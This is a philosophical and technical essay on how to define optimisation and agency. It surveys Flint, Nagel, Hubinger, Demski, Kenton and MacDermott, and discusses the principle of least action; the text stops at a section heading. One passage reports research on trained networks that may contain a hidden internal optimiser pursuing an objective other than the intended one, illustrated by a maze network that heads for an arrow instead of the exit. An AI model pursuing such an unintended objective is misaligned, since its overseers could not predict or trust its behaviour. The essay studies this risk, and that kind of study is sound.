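Flint's idea dates back at least to 1943, when the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a founding paper of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. They call an object's behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. They add that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, which means that the object receives signals about its distance from the goal and acts to reduce that distance. A torpedo that steers by the sound of a ship behaves purposefully in this sense. An ordinary clock is designed for a purpose, but its behaviour isn't purposeful because its movement has no final condition.

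In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) credit the 1943 paper with helping to separate goal-directed organisation from conscious intention and from an outside designer. The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the separation went too far. In his 1950 reply, he argued that the paper's definition covers almost everything, since nearly any process ends with one object in some definite relation to another. A stone that rolls downhill and stops against a wall fits the definition. Taylor also pointed out that people pursue things that do not exist. Someone who searches a dark room for matches that aren't there has a purpose, but there are no matches to provide signals that guide the search. He held that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about.

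Flint's definition handles part of this. A target is a set of possible configurations, so the builders can move towards a house that does not exist yet. But a team trying to build a perpetual motion machine is not optimising for that target under the definition, because it has no tendency to reach it, even though building one is clearly the team's purpose. This matters less for Flint than for the cyberneticists, because he claims to define optimisation and leaves intentions aside.

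Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, gave the most careful version of the older idea in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He describes a system by several variables and picks out a condition G, such as a normal body temperature. The system is goal-directed with respect to G if, when a change in one variable would by itself destroy G, other variables change to compensate. For example, when cold air would cool the body, blood vessels near the skin narrow and muscles shiver to keep it warm. Nagel later named two marks of such systems, plasticity and persistence. Plasticity is the ability to reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points, and persistence is the ability to stay on course towards it despite disturbances. These closely match Flint's broad basin and his requirement that the system return after a disturbance.

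The standard objection is that a pendulum seems to qualify. If we push the bob aside, a restoring force brings it back, and with some friction it comes to rest at the lowest point. Nagel replies that the relevant variables must be independent, meaning that the laws of nature would allow any combination of their values at a given moment. The pendulum fails because its displacement fixes the restoring force. The body passes because a person's blood vessels could be wide in cold air. A thermostat passes too, since a room can be at 15 degrees with the boiler off if somebody has cut the wire between the thermostat and the boiler.

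Nagel's independence requirement explains why a ball in a valley seems a poorer case of goal-seeking than a thermostat. A hillside can't fail to pull the ball downwards in the way that a boiler can fail to heat a room. But the test depends on which variables we consider relevant. A pendulum's position and velocity are independent at any moment, so it fails the test only if we treat displacement and force as the relevant variables instead. Flint has no such requirement, so he counts both the ball and the pendulum as optimising systems.

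### Attractors and learning

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objects in a review that Flint's definition is not especially new. Dynamical systems theory already uses the word "attractor" for a set of states towards which a system tends from a wide range of starting points, a comparison Flint also makes. Kosoy also argues that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a disturbance that leaves a system inside its basin can't stop it from heading for the target. In the program, overwriting the estimate with 3 moves it to another point in the basin.

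Kosoy is right that the clause adds nothing to the full definition. Flint wants to describe every system by the arrangement of all its atoms, so a disturbance that seems to change the rules instead of the state, such as a new barrier across the valley, just puts the system in another state. The clause is useful because it gets people to ask which disturbances a system can survive.

Kosoy's other, more serious objection is that this account ignores learning. Kosoy sees agency as optimisation plus learning, so an agent can steer many possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. Suppose somebody rewires a thermostat so that the signal for heat switches on a cooler. In a cold room the thermostat keeps sending the signal and the room gets colder, whereas a system that learns would notice and reverse the signal. Kosoy warns that if we ignore learning, we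 put the risks from AI in the same category as pandemics and runaway global warming, because bacteria and a warming climate also move towards a target. These risks need very different solutions.

One reader similarly asks whether a metal bar is an optimiser, since its temperature evens out from almost any starting distribution. López-Díaz and Gershenson think returning to an attractor isn't enough for agency, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour. The cell differs from the others because it produces and repairs the structures that keep it going, whereas a user chooses the thermostat's temperature. They count a self-maintaining organism as an agent only if it also anticipates what might happen and adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly.

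LessWrong's entry on optimisation, which Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, distinguishes optimisers from other systems by the best way to predict what they will do. The easiest way to predict the outcome of a game against the chess program Stockfish is to assume that its moves are aimed at winning. For a ball on a complicated mountain, it is better to follow the slope from place to place until the ball gets stuck in a pit, because assuming that the ball is trying to reach the foot of the mountain would give the wrong answer. By this standard, Stockfish is more of an optimiser than the ball, although both end up in a small set of states.

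Flint defends his definition by saying he never meant it to define agency. When a commenter asked whether a large black hole turns its galaxy into an optimising system, he said yes, and added that this is one reason why his definition is not yet a good account of agency. Altair likewise treats optimisation as a weaker notion than agency, and hopes that understanding it first will make agents easier to understand. Dovetail also accepts that attractors are optimisers, though boring ones. This settles Kosoy's objection about the meaning of "optimise", but not the charge that Flint's concept is a poor starting point for studying AI. Kosoy asked for an AI system that optimises but isn't an agent, and Flint's own example of a non-agent that optimises was a tree, which isn't an AI system.

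### Solving a problem in one step

John Wentworth objects that Flint's definition requires a path through time. An optimisation problem doesn't involve time, and a program can solve some problems without improving a guess step by step. To minimise x² − 6x + 10, it can work out the slope, 2x − 6, set it to zero and solve for x = 3. The program has no running estimate to disturb, and altering the slope formula halfway through would make the answer wrong. Yet it finds the best value as surely as gradient descent does.

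One reply is that the computer still passes through a sequence of physical states, so the starting point could be the state of the whole machine when the program starts. Wentworth answers that this state may lie outside the target set and have nothing in common with it, whereas Flint needs the target set to be a subset of the system's starting states. We could enlarge the basin to include every stage of a successful run, but the calculation would still not recover from most disturbances, and recovery is the main test in Flint's definition.

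Wentworth also notes that step-by-step methods often solve only part of a problem. A program that uses the quadratic formula may calculate the square root by repeated improvement, as Flint's program does, and then finish with ordinary arithmetic. The repeated part has a different objective from the whole problem, so a disturbance test on it would identify √2, say, as the target, when the user wanted to solve an equation.

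Flint set out to explain both optimisation algorithms and optimising physical processes. The objection succeeds against his account of algorithms, because his definition excludes some of the best ones. It is weaker against his account of physical processes, because a house, a tree, a heated room and the universe all change over time.

### How much smaller the target must be

The definition requires the target set to be smaller than the basin but doesn't specify by how much. One commenter asks whether a system would qualify if its target had one state fewer than the whole state space. Flint replies to a similar question that the degree of optimisation should depend on the ratio between the sizes of the target and the basin. A rock that stays wherever somebody puts it has a target as large as its basin, so its degree of optimisation is zero. Flint uses the same reasoning to conclude that the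 universe as a whole is at most an extremely weak optimising system. The reader at the Applied Physics Laboratory disagrees with any limit on the target's relative size and would judge a system by its behaviour instead.

A ratio is easy to inflate, and Yudkowsky's score has the same weakness. If a program only sets a 32-bit variable to zero, its target is one state out of about 4.3 billion. With a 64-bit variable, the target is one out of about 18 billion billion, though setting the longer variable to zero is no more of an achievement. We could inflate the ratio for any system by adding dummy variables to its description and a rule that resets them. The commenter who raised this problem suggests choosing the simplest adequate description, but doubts that different observers would always agree on one.

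Open-ended goals are also hard to describe with a fixed target set. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no final target, because at any speed they would prefer to go faster. Several commenters therefore proposed replacing the target set with a preference ordering and asking whether the system keeps moving up it despite disturbances. Flint is wary of this because, for any system, one can invent an ordering that the system moves up. He considers allowing only orderings with a short description, but calls this "quite dicey".

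### Recent attempts at a formal version

Dovetail takes the approach that Flint resisted. Its working definition of an optimising system is one whose trajectory goes up a given state ordering. One can always measure the strength of the optimisation by how far up the ordering the system moves and how long it keeps going. If the state space has a probability measure, one can also calculate the strength in bits and bits per unit of time. Robustness and retargetability apply only if one can attribute the optimisation to a particular region of the system, which Dovetail calls the optimiser. Flint uses return after disturbance to test whether a system optimises at all, while Dovetail treats it as an additional property that some optimising systems have.

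The ordering can represent the traveller who always wants to go faster, but Altair acknowledges that it also brings back the problem of invented goals. A test of robustness would help, and he begins to develop one in his draft *The optimization toolbox*, for a fixed system, ordering, starting state and length of time. Krakovna and Kumar had earlier tried Flint's definition in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows simple fixed rules. Dovetail concedes in *Our research agenda* that its research problems lack well-defined success criteria.

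Two articles from December 2025 replace the target set with entropy, in the sense of uncertainty about a system's state. If many starting states lead to a few end states, we become less uncertain about which state the system is in. Daniel C, in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, calls this a "convergent attractor" and argues that it can exist only in part of an isolated system, because total entropy can't fall. An agent that makes one part more orderly must release heat into the surroundings, store the disorder in its own memory, or use information it already has.

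A coin shows how the last two differ. Suppose a machine with a blank memory finds a coin that is equally likely to show heads or tails. It records which side is up and turns the coin to heads if necessary. The coin's entropy falls from 1 bit to zero, but the memory's entropy rises from zero to 1 bit, so the total is unchanged. If the machine already had a correct record, the coin and the record together started with only 1 bit of entropy, because each determined the other. The machine can then turn the coin to heads without adding entropy to its memory. The entropy changes would be the same if the machine always turned the coin to tails, so we still have to name the target separately.

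The other article, *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, explains a theorem that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2004. It compares the uncertainty about an environment before and after something acts on it. A "blind" policy chooses its actions without any information about the environment's state, while a "sighted" one has some. The theorem says that

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;A)

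Here ΔH is the reduction in entropy a policy achieves, and ΔH_blind is the largest reduction any blind policy could achieve from any starting distribution. I(X;A) is the mutual information between the environment's initial state X and the action A, or how many bits we learn about one by knowing the other. Each bit of reduction beyond what a blind policy could achieve therefore requires at least one bit of mutual information.

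The article illustrates the setup with a guessing game. A computer picks one of the 32 possible strings of five bits at random, and the player enters a string too. If they match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs its own string. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible. The output has 5 bits of entropy if the player's choice makes no difference. The best blind choice, any fixed string except 00000, reduces this only to 4.94. Seeing the first bit of the computer's string lets the player reduce it to 4.85, and seeing all five lets the player match the string every time, which reduces it to zero. Information doesn't guarantee a reduction, since a player who sees all five bits but always enters the opposite of each one achieves none.

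The theorem partly provides the distinction Kosoy wanted. A valley brings a ball to the bottom without anything acting on information about where the ball started, so the ball's arrival there is no evidence of a model. Something that reduces entropy by more than any blind policy could must have information about its environment. But having information is much less than learning. A thermostat gets information from its thermometer, and the article treats mutual information as probably necessary for a model of the world but not sufficient.

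Both entropy results also require a division that Flint's definition was meant to avoid. Daniel C separates the agent from the subsystem it optimises and from the rest of the environment, and Touchette and Lloyd separate the action from the environment. We can separate a thermostat's wall unit from the room, but for Flint's tree we would first have to decide which part of the tree acts and which part it acts on.

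## Optimisation as something inside the system

Flint's definition does not require us to say which part of a tree does the optimising, but some researchers think we have to. They argue that an optimiser must contain a certain kind of mechanism, and that behaviour alone never shows that a thing optimises, because an object can reliably bring about a result without optimising. Their case starts from two examples that Daniel Filan made well known, a bottle cap and a liver.

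### The bottle cap and the liver

Filan's examples are aimed at definitions under which a system optimises an objective if the objective is met much better than it would be if the system were absent or behaved at random. Suppose an open bottle of water in a kitchen has one chance in a thousand of still being full after a month, while a capped bottle is sure to be. Compared with the open bottle, the full one scores about 10 bits, even though the cap is only a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in.

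The liver is a harder case. A person without one can't earn money, and if the rest of the body works normally, it is difficult to think of anything else the liver could do that would bring in much more. So the liver comes close to maximising its owner's bank balance, but Filan thinks it is wrong to say it optimises for this. It would be better to say that it breaks down waste products and makes proteins.

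Yudkowsky answers the first example in *Measuring Optimization Power* by adding that we should treat something as an optimiser only if no better description of it leaves out optimisation. If a coin always comes up heads, we can say just that, without adding that the coin has a goal. Likewise, the cap's shape explains why the water stays in, so the cap isn't an optimiser. Filan brings in the liver because it has no mechanical description that short.

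This answer also makes optimisation depend on what the observer knows. Yudkowsky accepts the consequence that a sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain as moving parts, without needing to attribute goals to the human. Filan wants a definition that still applies once somebody understands the system. He points out that an optimisation algorithm seems to be one even to a person who can follow it down to the physical level. Gradient descent supports his point, since a student can work through every step on paper and still regard it as optimisation.

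Flint excludes the cap for a different reason. In *The ground of optimization*, the states with the water inside the bottle make up both the basin and the target, so the basin contains no states from which the system could move towards the target. If somebody puts a drop of water outside, it doesn't go back in. A cap with sensors and arms that fetched the drop would qualify. Flint rejects the question about the liver because he doesn't expect to find one part of a person that does the optimising.

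Filan's practical concern is that programmers may train a piece of software and install it without knowing that it runs an optimisation of its own, perhaps for something they didn't want. They need to know whether the software itself optimises, ideally from its code and before they run it. Learning that the software and its surroundings together form an optimising system doesn't help them much.

Another suggestion is to classify things by their origins, since a designer optimised the cap and natural selection shaped the liver. Perhaps a thing is "downstream" of an optimiser if its existence greatly advances the optimiser's objective. Filan replies that the Earth's crust would then be downstream of somebody's efforts to build Holiday Inns, since the hotels couldn't exist without the crust. Requiring that the optimiser helped to produce the thing would exclude the crust, but we would still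 learn only the thing's purpose, and Filan wanted to know what it does.

### Search as the mechanism

Because of the bottle cap, Hubinger and colleagues define optimisers by what happens inside them. On their definition, a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. A chess program that examines thousands of continuations and scores each position qualifies. The definition excludes the bottle cap and the liver, as well as a thermostat, which stores a set temperature but never compares alternatives. Like Flint's definition, it also excludes a program that minimises x² − 6x + 10 by solving an equation.

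Under this definition, two systems can behave identically even though only one is an optimiser. For example, two navigation devices might give the same directions for every pair of addresses in a town. One compares possible routes by their length, while the other looks up the answer in a table that its maker compiled in advance. Only the first is an optimiser. If the council closes a bridge and both devices receive the update, the first finds another route, while the second still directs drivers over the closed bridge.

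Hubinger gives this kind of case as his main reason for preferring a definition by mechanism. In an interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, he imagines training a neural network on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit. One network may learn to head for the exit and another for the arrow. They behave the same way in those mazes, but go to different places in a larger maze with the arrow in the middle. Filan objects that training selects networks for their behaviour, so behaviour should be easier to reason about. Hubinger agrees that training mostly works this way, but replies that behaviour can't explain why training produces one of two networks that behave alike. The explanation depends on which internal arrangement the training process favours, perhaps because it is simpler.

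An optimiser can also have a different objective from the process that produced it. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an analogy. To a first approximation, natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes, and it produced human brains, which search for plans that serve their own objectives. Someone who decides not to have children may be pursuing such an objective successfully while doing badly by evolution's. So if we find an optimiser inside a larger process, we can't infer the larger process's objective from it, or even conclude that the larger process has one.

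The definition is less precise than it looks. Hubinger and colleagues admit that they assume search gives a system a coherent objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. It may also be unclear whether a system is searching at all. In *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, Wolpert and Korbel (2025) point out that we can say which computation a physical system performs only after choosing a decoding, a rule that translates its physical states into the variables of a computation. The same system may perform a different computation under a different decoding.

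The argument uses a universal computer, a machine that can run any program given to it as part of its input. If we can decode a natural system as a universal computer, we can also consider only the states that stand for one chosen program and its input. Under this narrower decoding, the system computes whatever that program does, which could be a search for the shortest route or for the longest. A laptop's designer fixes the decoding in advance, but nobody did this for a brain.

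The search test is still useful. If a decoding is so elaborate that it performs most of the computation itself, we have little reason to credit the system with the result. But we then need a rule for which decodings are simple enough, just as behavioural definitions needed a rule for which goals are simple enough.

Researchers have begun to look for search and planning inside trained networks. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues examined a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The network had no built-in planning procedure, but the researchers could read from its internal activity the directions in which it would later push the boxes, and they could change its behaviour by altering that activity. It seemed to extend its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. In the same year researchers at Anthropic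 reported that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, often settles on candidates for the final word before it starts the second line. When they suppressed the candidate "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". Both results are good evidence of planning, but weaker evidence of optimisation as Hubinger and colleagues define it, because neither study isolated an explicit objective function that the network used to score its options.

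### Selection and control

Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* in response to the search definition, which he thinks covers only half of what people mean by optimisation. A selection process can produce any candidate in its search space, evaluate it and try again, and only the final choice matters. A control process has only one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile can't fly ten courses and keep the best, and each turn it makes changes which turns it can make next.

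Demski discusses a series of systems that runs from inert objects to machines that search:

| System | Adjusts to what it senses | Represents its target explicitly | Searches through options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plant | Yes | Apparently not | No |
| Guided missile | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The search definition counts the chess program as an optimiser, but nothing above it in the table. It therefore excludes the bottle cap and also a missile that tracks an aircraft and calculates each turn from a formula, even though the missile has a simple model of the world and can hit a target trying to escape. Demski thinks systems start to resemble agents somewhere before the last row, but he doesn't say where.

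The chess program is both a selector and a controller. It chooses each move by selection, and it is a controller because it has to play each game once, move by move. It does well as a selector if it finds the moves that its own scoring rule rates highest, and as a controller if it wins. A program that badly overvalued its knights could therefore be an excellent selector and still lose most of its games.

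Engineers often use selection to find a good controller, by searching through many designs. A good search algorithm also needs something like control to decide which candidate to examine next, since every evaluation takes time. Demski tries several ways to distinguish the two sharply, such as asking whether only the end result matters or every step does. That test misclassifies natural selection, which he considers an obvious case of selection even though organisms live and die at every step and there is no final output. He suspects that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system instead of two kinds of system, but says he is still somewhat confused. If he is right, we can't expect to classify every system by inspecting its parts.

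### Systems that could have had another goal

Retargetability can identify an optimising mechanism without requiring that it search. Flint uses retargetability to compare optimising systems, but it could also serve as the definition. On one version, a thing is an optimiser if, for each of a wide range of other objectives, we can briefly describe a change that would turn it into a system that scores unusually well on that objective. The description must be much shorter than a description of the new system from scratch. It must also say concretely what to change, since otherwise a rock would qualify through the description "this rock, but very good at optimising".

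A toaster makes toast well but fails the test, because knowing how it works hardly helps anybody build a machine that sorts letters or plays chess. A person passes, because someone with different values would apply the same abilities to different ends. A thermostat is in between. We can set its dial to any temperature from perhaps 5 to 30 degrees, but no small change will make it control humidity.

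This definition works poorly for specialised systems. If a chess program consists mostly of rules of thumb about chess, no short change will make it play Go. Defenders of the definition can answer that if the program also contains a general search procedure, we can keep that and replace the rest. But a program with only excellent rules about chess would fail the test and could still beat most people. The definition measures how general a mechanism is, and a specialised system can be a powerful optimiser in its own domain.

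### Would it have acted differently?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent causally, as a system that would change how it chooses its actions if those actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would choose a different one if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that blocks a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider, so its fit is an accident.

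They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If we change the ice so that the mouse reaches its chosen square with probability only 0.25, the two figures swap. A mouse that has had time to learn about the new ice will then change its rule and choose left, because its actions now have different consequences.

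Two further interventions show why the mouse adapts. If we give the mouse the same chance of getting cheese wherever it ends up, it stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. If we stop its choice from affecting anything that follows, it stops adapting to the cheese as well, so it was adapting because of the consequences. Kenton and colleagues turn these checks into an algorithm that identifies which variables in a system are decisions and which are goals. They prove that the algorithm is correct under five assumptions, including that agents always respond to a change in the best possible way. A real mouse that learns slowly or makes mistakes may not meet that assumption.

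A thermostat by itself fails the test because, like the rewired one described earlier, it keeps sending its signal for heat even when that signal switches on a cooler. But if its designers had known it would control a cooler, they would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same of most AI systems that learn by trial and error, because the training process adapts but the finished policy, once frozen, doesn't.

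A falling rock does worse on this test. We can treat its motion as the supposed decision and its landing place as the outcome. If somebody puts a machine at the bottom of the cliff that grinds whatever lands in it to dust, the rock still falls exactly as before, because its motion depends on gravity and the air around it, and the machine changes neither. A gust of wind would alter the rock's path, but only by pushing on it, not by changing where a given path leads. Including the rock's history doesn't help if it simply broke off the cliff. If a person dropped it to crack a nut, the person and the rock together pass, since the person would have tried something else if falling rocks didn't crack nuts.

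The test also gives sensible answers about Filan's liver and the bottle cap. The liver isn't optimising for money, because it would go on filtering blood as before if an employer started paying people more for having badly filtered blood. Likewise, the bottle cap wouldn't loosen itself if its owner began to want the water out. Kenton and colleagues are still testing the system's behaviour rather than looking for a mechanism inside it, but they ask how it would behave under changed conditions, which an observer would probably never see without intervening.

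### Measuring how well a goal predicts decisions

Systems can adapt more or less, and pass or fail is a crude verdict. MacDermott and colleagues, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. For a policy π and a utility function U, the score is

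MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log (1/n_D) ) ]

Here D is a decision, Pa_D is everything that directly influences it, and n_D is the number of options. Each π′ is the most random policy that achieves a given level of expected utility. The expression in the inner brackets measures how much better π′ predicts a decision than guessing that all options are equally likely. We add up these improvements, average them over what the system really does, and keep the π′ that predicts best.

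With a single decision, π′ chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's expected utility and β measures competence. At β = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. In the earlier example, a mouse finds the cheese 80% of the time, with a utility of 1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. The best fit is β = ln 2, which gives the two options weights of 2 and ½, and so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The score is then 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits, as given earlier.

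MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in one top corner and has to reach the other without stepping on the cliff along the top row, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. When they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell towards zero, as it should. In a second experiment they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and used an optimal policy each time. The score fell again, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal. When they instead used the measure to select the utility function, the score stayed high, because the policies headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares in particular.

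They also prove two results that bear on earlier examples. A system scores zero for any utility function that its decisions can't affect. And if its decisions are linked to a distant result only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate result as for the distant one. For example, if a liver affects its owner's income only through the owner's health, it must be at least as goal-directed towards health as towards income. That explains why "it keeps the body healthy" sounds like the better description, though the liver's score for income may still be above zero.

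The score depends heavily on which variables we choose. Any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score when we measure goals over its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. This is the old problem that a bottle cap is perfect at behaving like a bottle cap. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by measuring goals over other variables, such as the state of the world, but somebody has to choose those variables. They also warn that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different surroundings. They think examining the mechanism could help with both problems, but in 2024 they considered the study of neural networks' internal workings too immature to rely on.

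### Natural selection and trees

The main objection to requiring a mechanism is that it excludes some of the things people most want to count as optimisers. Natural selection has produced eyes and wings without any record of an objective. Altair's *Draft* introduction to optimisation describes evolution as extremely decentralised but clearly unlike ordinary chemistry on the surface of a planet. Hubinger and colleagues call evolution the optimiser that produced human brains, but by their own definition it isn't one, because nothing in it explicitly represents reproductive success. They say they offer evolution only as an analogy, which they don't expect to survive close scrutiny.

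We could require a search but not an explicit objective. Natural selection would then qualify, since many variants arise and those that reproduce persist. But it would be hard to say what isn't a search, because molecules in a cooling liquid also pass through many arrangements, and the stable ones last.

Trees would still fail, because a growing tree doesn't try out alternatives in any obvious sense. Hubinger and colleagues accept this and say that plants only carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. That puts a tree in the same class as a bottle cap, as something that was optimised but doesn't optimise. But a tree gathers water and light in many different environments and can grow a new trunk after being felled, and a cap does nothing comparable. Kenton and colleagues' approach could count the tree as an optimiser by including its evolutionary history, since trees would have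 evolved differently if growing towards the light had not benefited them. The verdict would then apply to the whole lineage, whereas Flint was asking about a single tree growing in a sealed region.

Demski suggests that someone might devise a measure of "control power" that would be very low for bottle caps and high for systems with elaborate feedback, whether or not they search. Trees would probably count as optimisers under such a measure, but nobody in this debate has supplied one. Until someone does, the search definition is more useful to Filan's programmers, who need to know how one component will behave in untested conditions. It is a poor guide to which physical processes optimise, because it excludes trees for lacking a search they don't need.

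## The view that physical laws make the universe optimise

Physicists can find a thrown ball's path by comparing all the paths it might have taken and picking the one for which a certain quantity is smallest, even though the ball doesn't search, receive feedback or store a goal. They treat planets, light rays and electric fields in much the same way. This is the main reason for thinking that physical laws make the universe optimise, whatever mechanisms its parts contain.

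The quantity is called the action, and the method applies to much of physics. *Exploring the action landscape with trial world-lines* mentions that Newton's second law, Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, and the Schrödinger equation of quantum mechanics all follow from a single condition on the action. David Hilbert derived the equations of general relativity from an action in 1915, and particle physicists usually state a new theory by writing down its action. Hossenfelder concludes that modern cosmology and particle physics both work by specifying exactly in which way our world is "the best". If that is right, everything that happens involves optimisation, and trees and thermostats are special cases.

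### From least time to least action

The idea began with the study of light. In 1662 Pierre de Fermat showed that a ray passing from air into water takes the quickest route between its two end points. Light is slower in water, so the quickest route bends, covering more distance in air and less in water than a straight line would. Glick's *The Principle of Least Action and Teleological Explanation in Physics* repeats the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison with a lifeguard, who reaches a swimmer soonest by running along the beach for a while before entering the water.

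Pierre Maupertuis accepted Newton's belief that light speeds up in water, so he had to give up the principle of least time. In 1744 he proposed that light minimises its action, which he defined as mass times speed times distance, added up along the path. According to *Mathematizing Metaphysics* (Veldman, 2023), Maupertuis held that the Creator had given nature the purpose of working as simply and efficiently as possible, and he called the action "the true expense of Nature".

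*On a general Method of expressing the Paths of Light* (Hamilton, 1833) recounts how Fermat and Maupertuis minimised the same quantity but disagreed about whether light takes the quickest path. Each transparent medium has a refractive index, which is about 1 for air and 1.33 for water. Fermat took the speed of light to be inversely proportional to the index, so his total time was proportional to length times index, summed over the parts of the path. Maupertuis minimised speed times distance and took the speed to be proportional to the index, so his total was proportional to the same sum. This is a problem for the view that physical laws make the universe optimise, because finding that a path minimises some number doesn't tell us what, if anything, nature economises.

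Leonhard Euler, working independently, applied an equivalent principle to bodies moving under central forces, and Joseph-Louis Lagrange extended it to systems of interacting bodies. The modern version, due to William Rowan Hamilton, uses a different action. At each moment we subtract the system's potential energy V from its kinetic energy T, then add up the differences over the whole journey:

S = ∫ (T − V) dt

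Suppose somebody throws a one-kilogram ball straight up and catches it at the same height two seconds later. If we round the acceleration of gravity to 10 metres per second squared, the ball rises 5 metres. We can compare this flight with imaginary ones that start and end in the same place at the same times, but stretch or squash the real flight vertically:

| Greatest height (metres) | Action (joule-seconds) |
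|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | −25 |
| 5 | −33.3 |
| 7.5 | −25 |
| 10 | 0 |

Time spent high up lowers the action, because we subtract the potential energy. But to go higher in the same two seconds, the ball must move faster, which raises the action. The ball's actual path is the one where these two effects combine to give the lowest action.

We need to know where and when the ball lands to do this calculation, so the ball can seem to move as it does now for the sake of where it will be later. Feynman asked how light could find the quickest path, and whether it smells the nearby paths and compares them. Max Planck took the appearance of purpose more seriously. In his 1937 lecture *Religion and Natural Science*, he compared photons to intelligent human beings who always choose the quickest path to their goal. He also thought the principle of least action came closest to the ideal aim of theoretical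 research. Relativity had overturned many other laws, but this principle survived because the action is the same for observers in different states of uniform motion.

### The action is not always least

Hamilton already rejected the idea that nature uses as little action as possible, because it often uses more than it needs to. For example, suppose an eye is inside a hollow spherical mirror with a radius of 2 metres, 1 metre from the centre. The eye sees itself reflected at the nearest point of the mirror, 1 metre away, and at the opposite point, 3 metres away. Light takes both paths, although the first is shorter than neighbouring reflected paths and the second is longer.

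He therefore renamed the principle the "Law of Stationary Action". A path's action is stationary if tiny changes to the path leave the action the same to a first approximation. A walker's height is likewise stationary at the bottom of a valley, on a hilltop and at the top of a mountain pass, where a small step in any direction hardly changes it.

A mass on a spring shows how the minimum disappears. Moriconi (2021), in *Condition for minimal Harmonic Oscillator Action*, writes each alternative path as the real path plus a detour that is zero at both ends. For this system, the action of the alternative is the action of the real path plus the action of the detour on its own. The real path therefore has the least action only if every detour has a positive action. Consider a detour that swings out once and comes back, reaching a greatest distance κ during a journey that lasts a time τ. Its action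 is

S = (mκ²τ/4)(π²/τ² − ω²)

where m is the mass and ω is 2π divided by the period of the spring. This is positive only if τ is less than π/ω, which is half a period. Moriconi goes on to prove that below half a period all other detours have a positive action as well.

Suppose the mass is one kilogram, a full swing takes two seconds and the detour reaches 10 centimetres. On a journey of half a second, the detour adds 0.037 joule-seconds to the action, so the real path has less action. On a journey of one and a half seconds, the detour subtracts 0.021, so the real path no longer has the least action. It doesn't have the most either, because a detour of the same size that swings to one side and then the other adds 0.029. On a journey of exactly half a period, or one second, the principle may not select a single path. A mass that starts at the centre returns there after one second however widely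 it swings, and all these swings have the same action.

In *When action is not least*, Gray and Taylor (2007) examine motion along a line more generally and show that the action is always least for a short enough journey. For a ball in uniform gravity, it stays least however long the flight lasts. In most other cases, the action of a long enough journey is at a saddle point, smaller than for some neighbouring paths and larger than for others. It is never a true maximum, because small, fast wiggles in the path can always raise it by adding kinetic energy. By the same reasoning, the long reflected path in Hamilton's mirror example is the longest only among paths that go straight to the mirror and straight back.

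Saddle points also count against Leibniz's weaker view that nature always makes some quantity either a minimum or a maximum. Every short stretch of the path still minimises the action, as a defender of least action could point out, but this doesn't make the whole path optimal. For example, if an aircraft flew from London to Paris the long way round the world, along a great circle, every short stretch of the flight would be the shortest route between its own ends, but the whole flight would not minimise distance.

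Veldman disputes the common claim among historians that mirrors refuted Maupertuis at once, since he could have answered that nature prefers a minimum wherever the geometry allows one. On Veldman's account, the theory failed because it could not meet three demands together: that action should behave like a budget, that nature should always minimise it, and that the principle should cover every physical process. A budget needs a meaningful zero, and the action has none. The mathematician Patrick d'Arcy also pointed out that a simple substitution turns Maupertuis's action into the sum over time of mass times speed squared, a quantity that Leibniz thought was conserved. This made it unclear whether nature minimised the quantity or kept it constant. Maupertuis also needed three versions of his principle, for light, for collisions and for bodies at rest, each minimising a different quantity.

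Hamilton's action covers far more of physics, which makes the last complaint much weaker. The other two still apply. If we measure the ball's potential energy from the floor instead of from the thrower's hand, the action of every flight in the table changes by the same amount, so zero action doesn't mean that nature has used up nothing.

### Why the end point is not a goal

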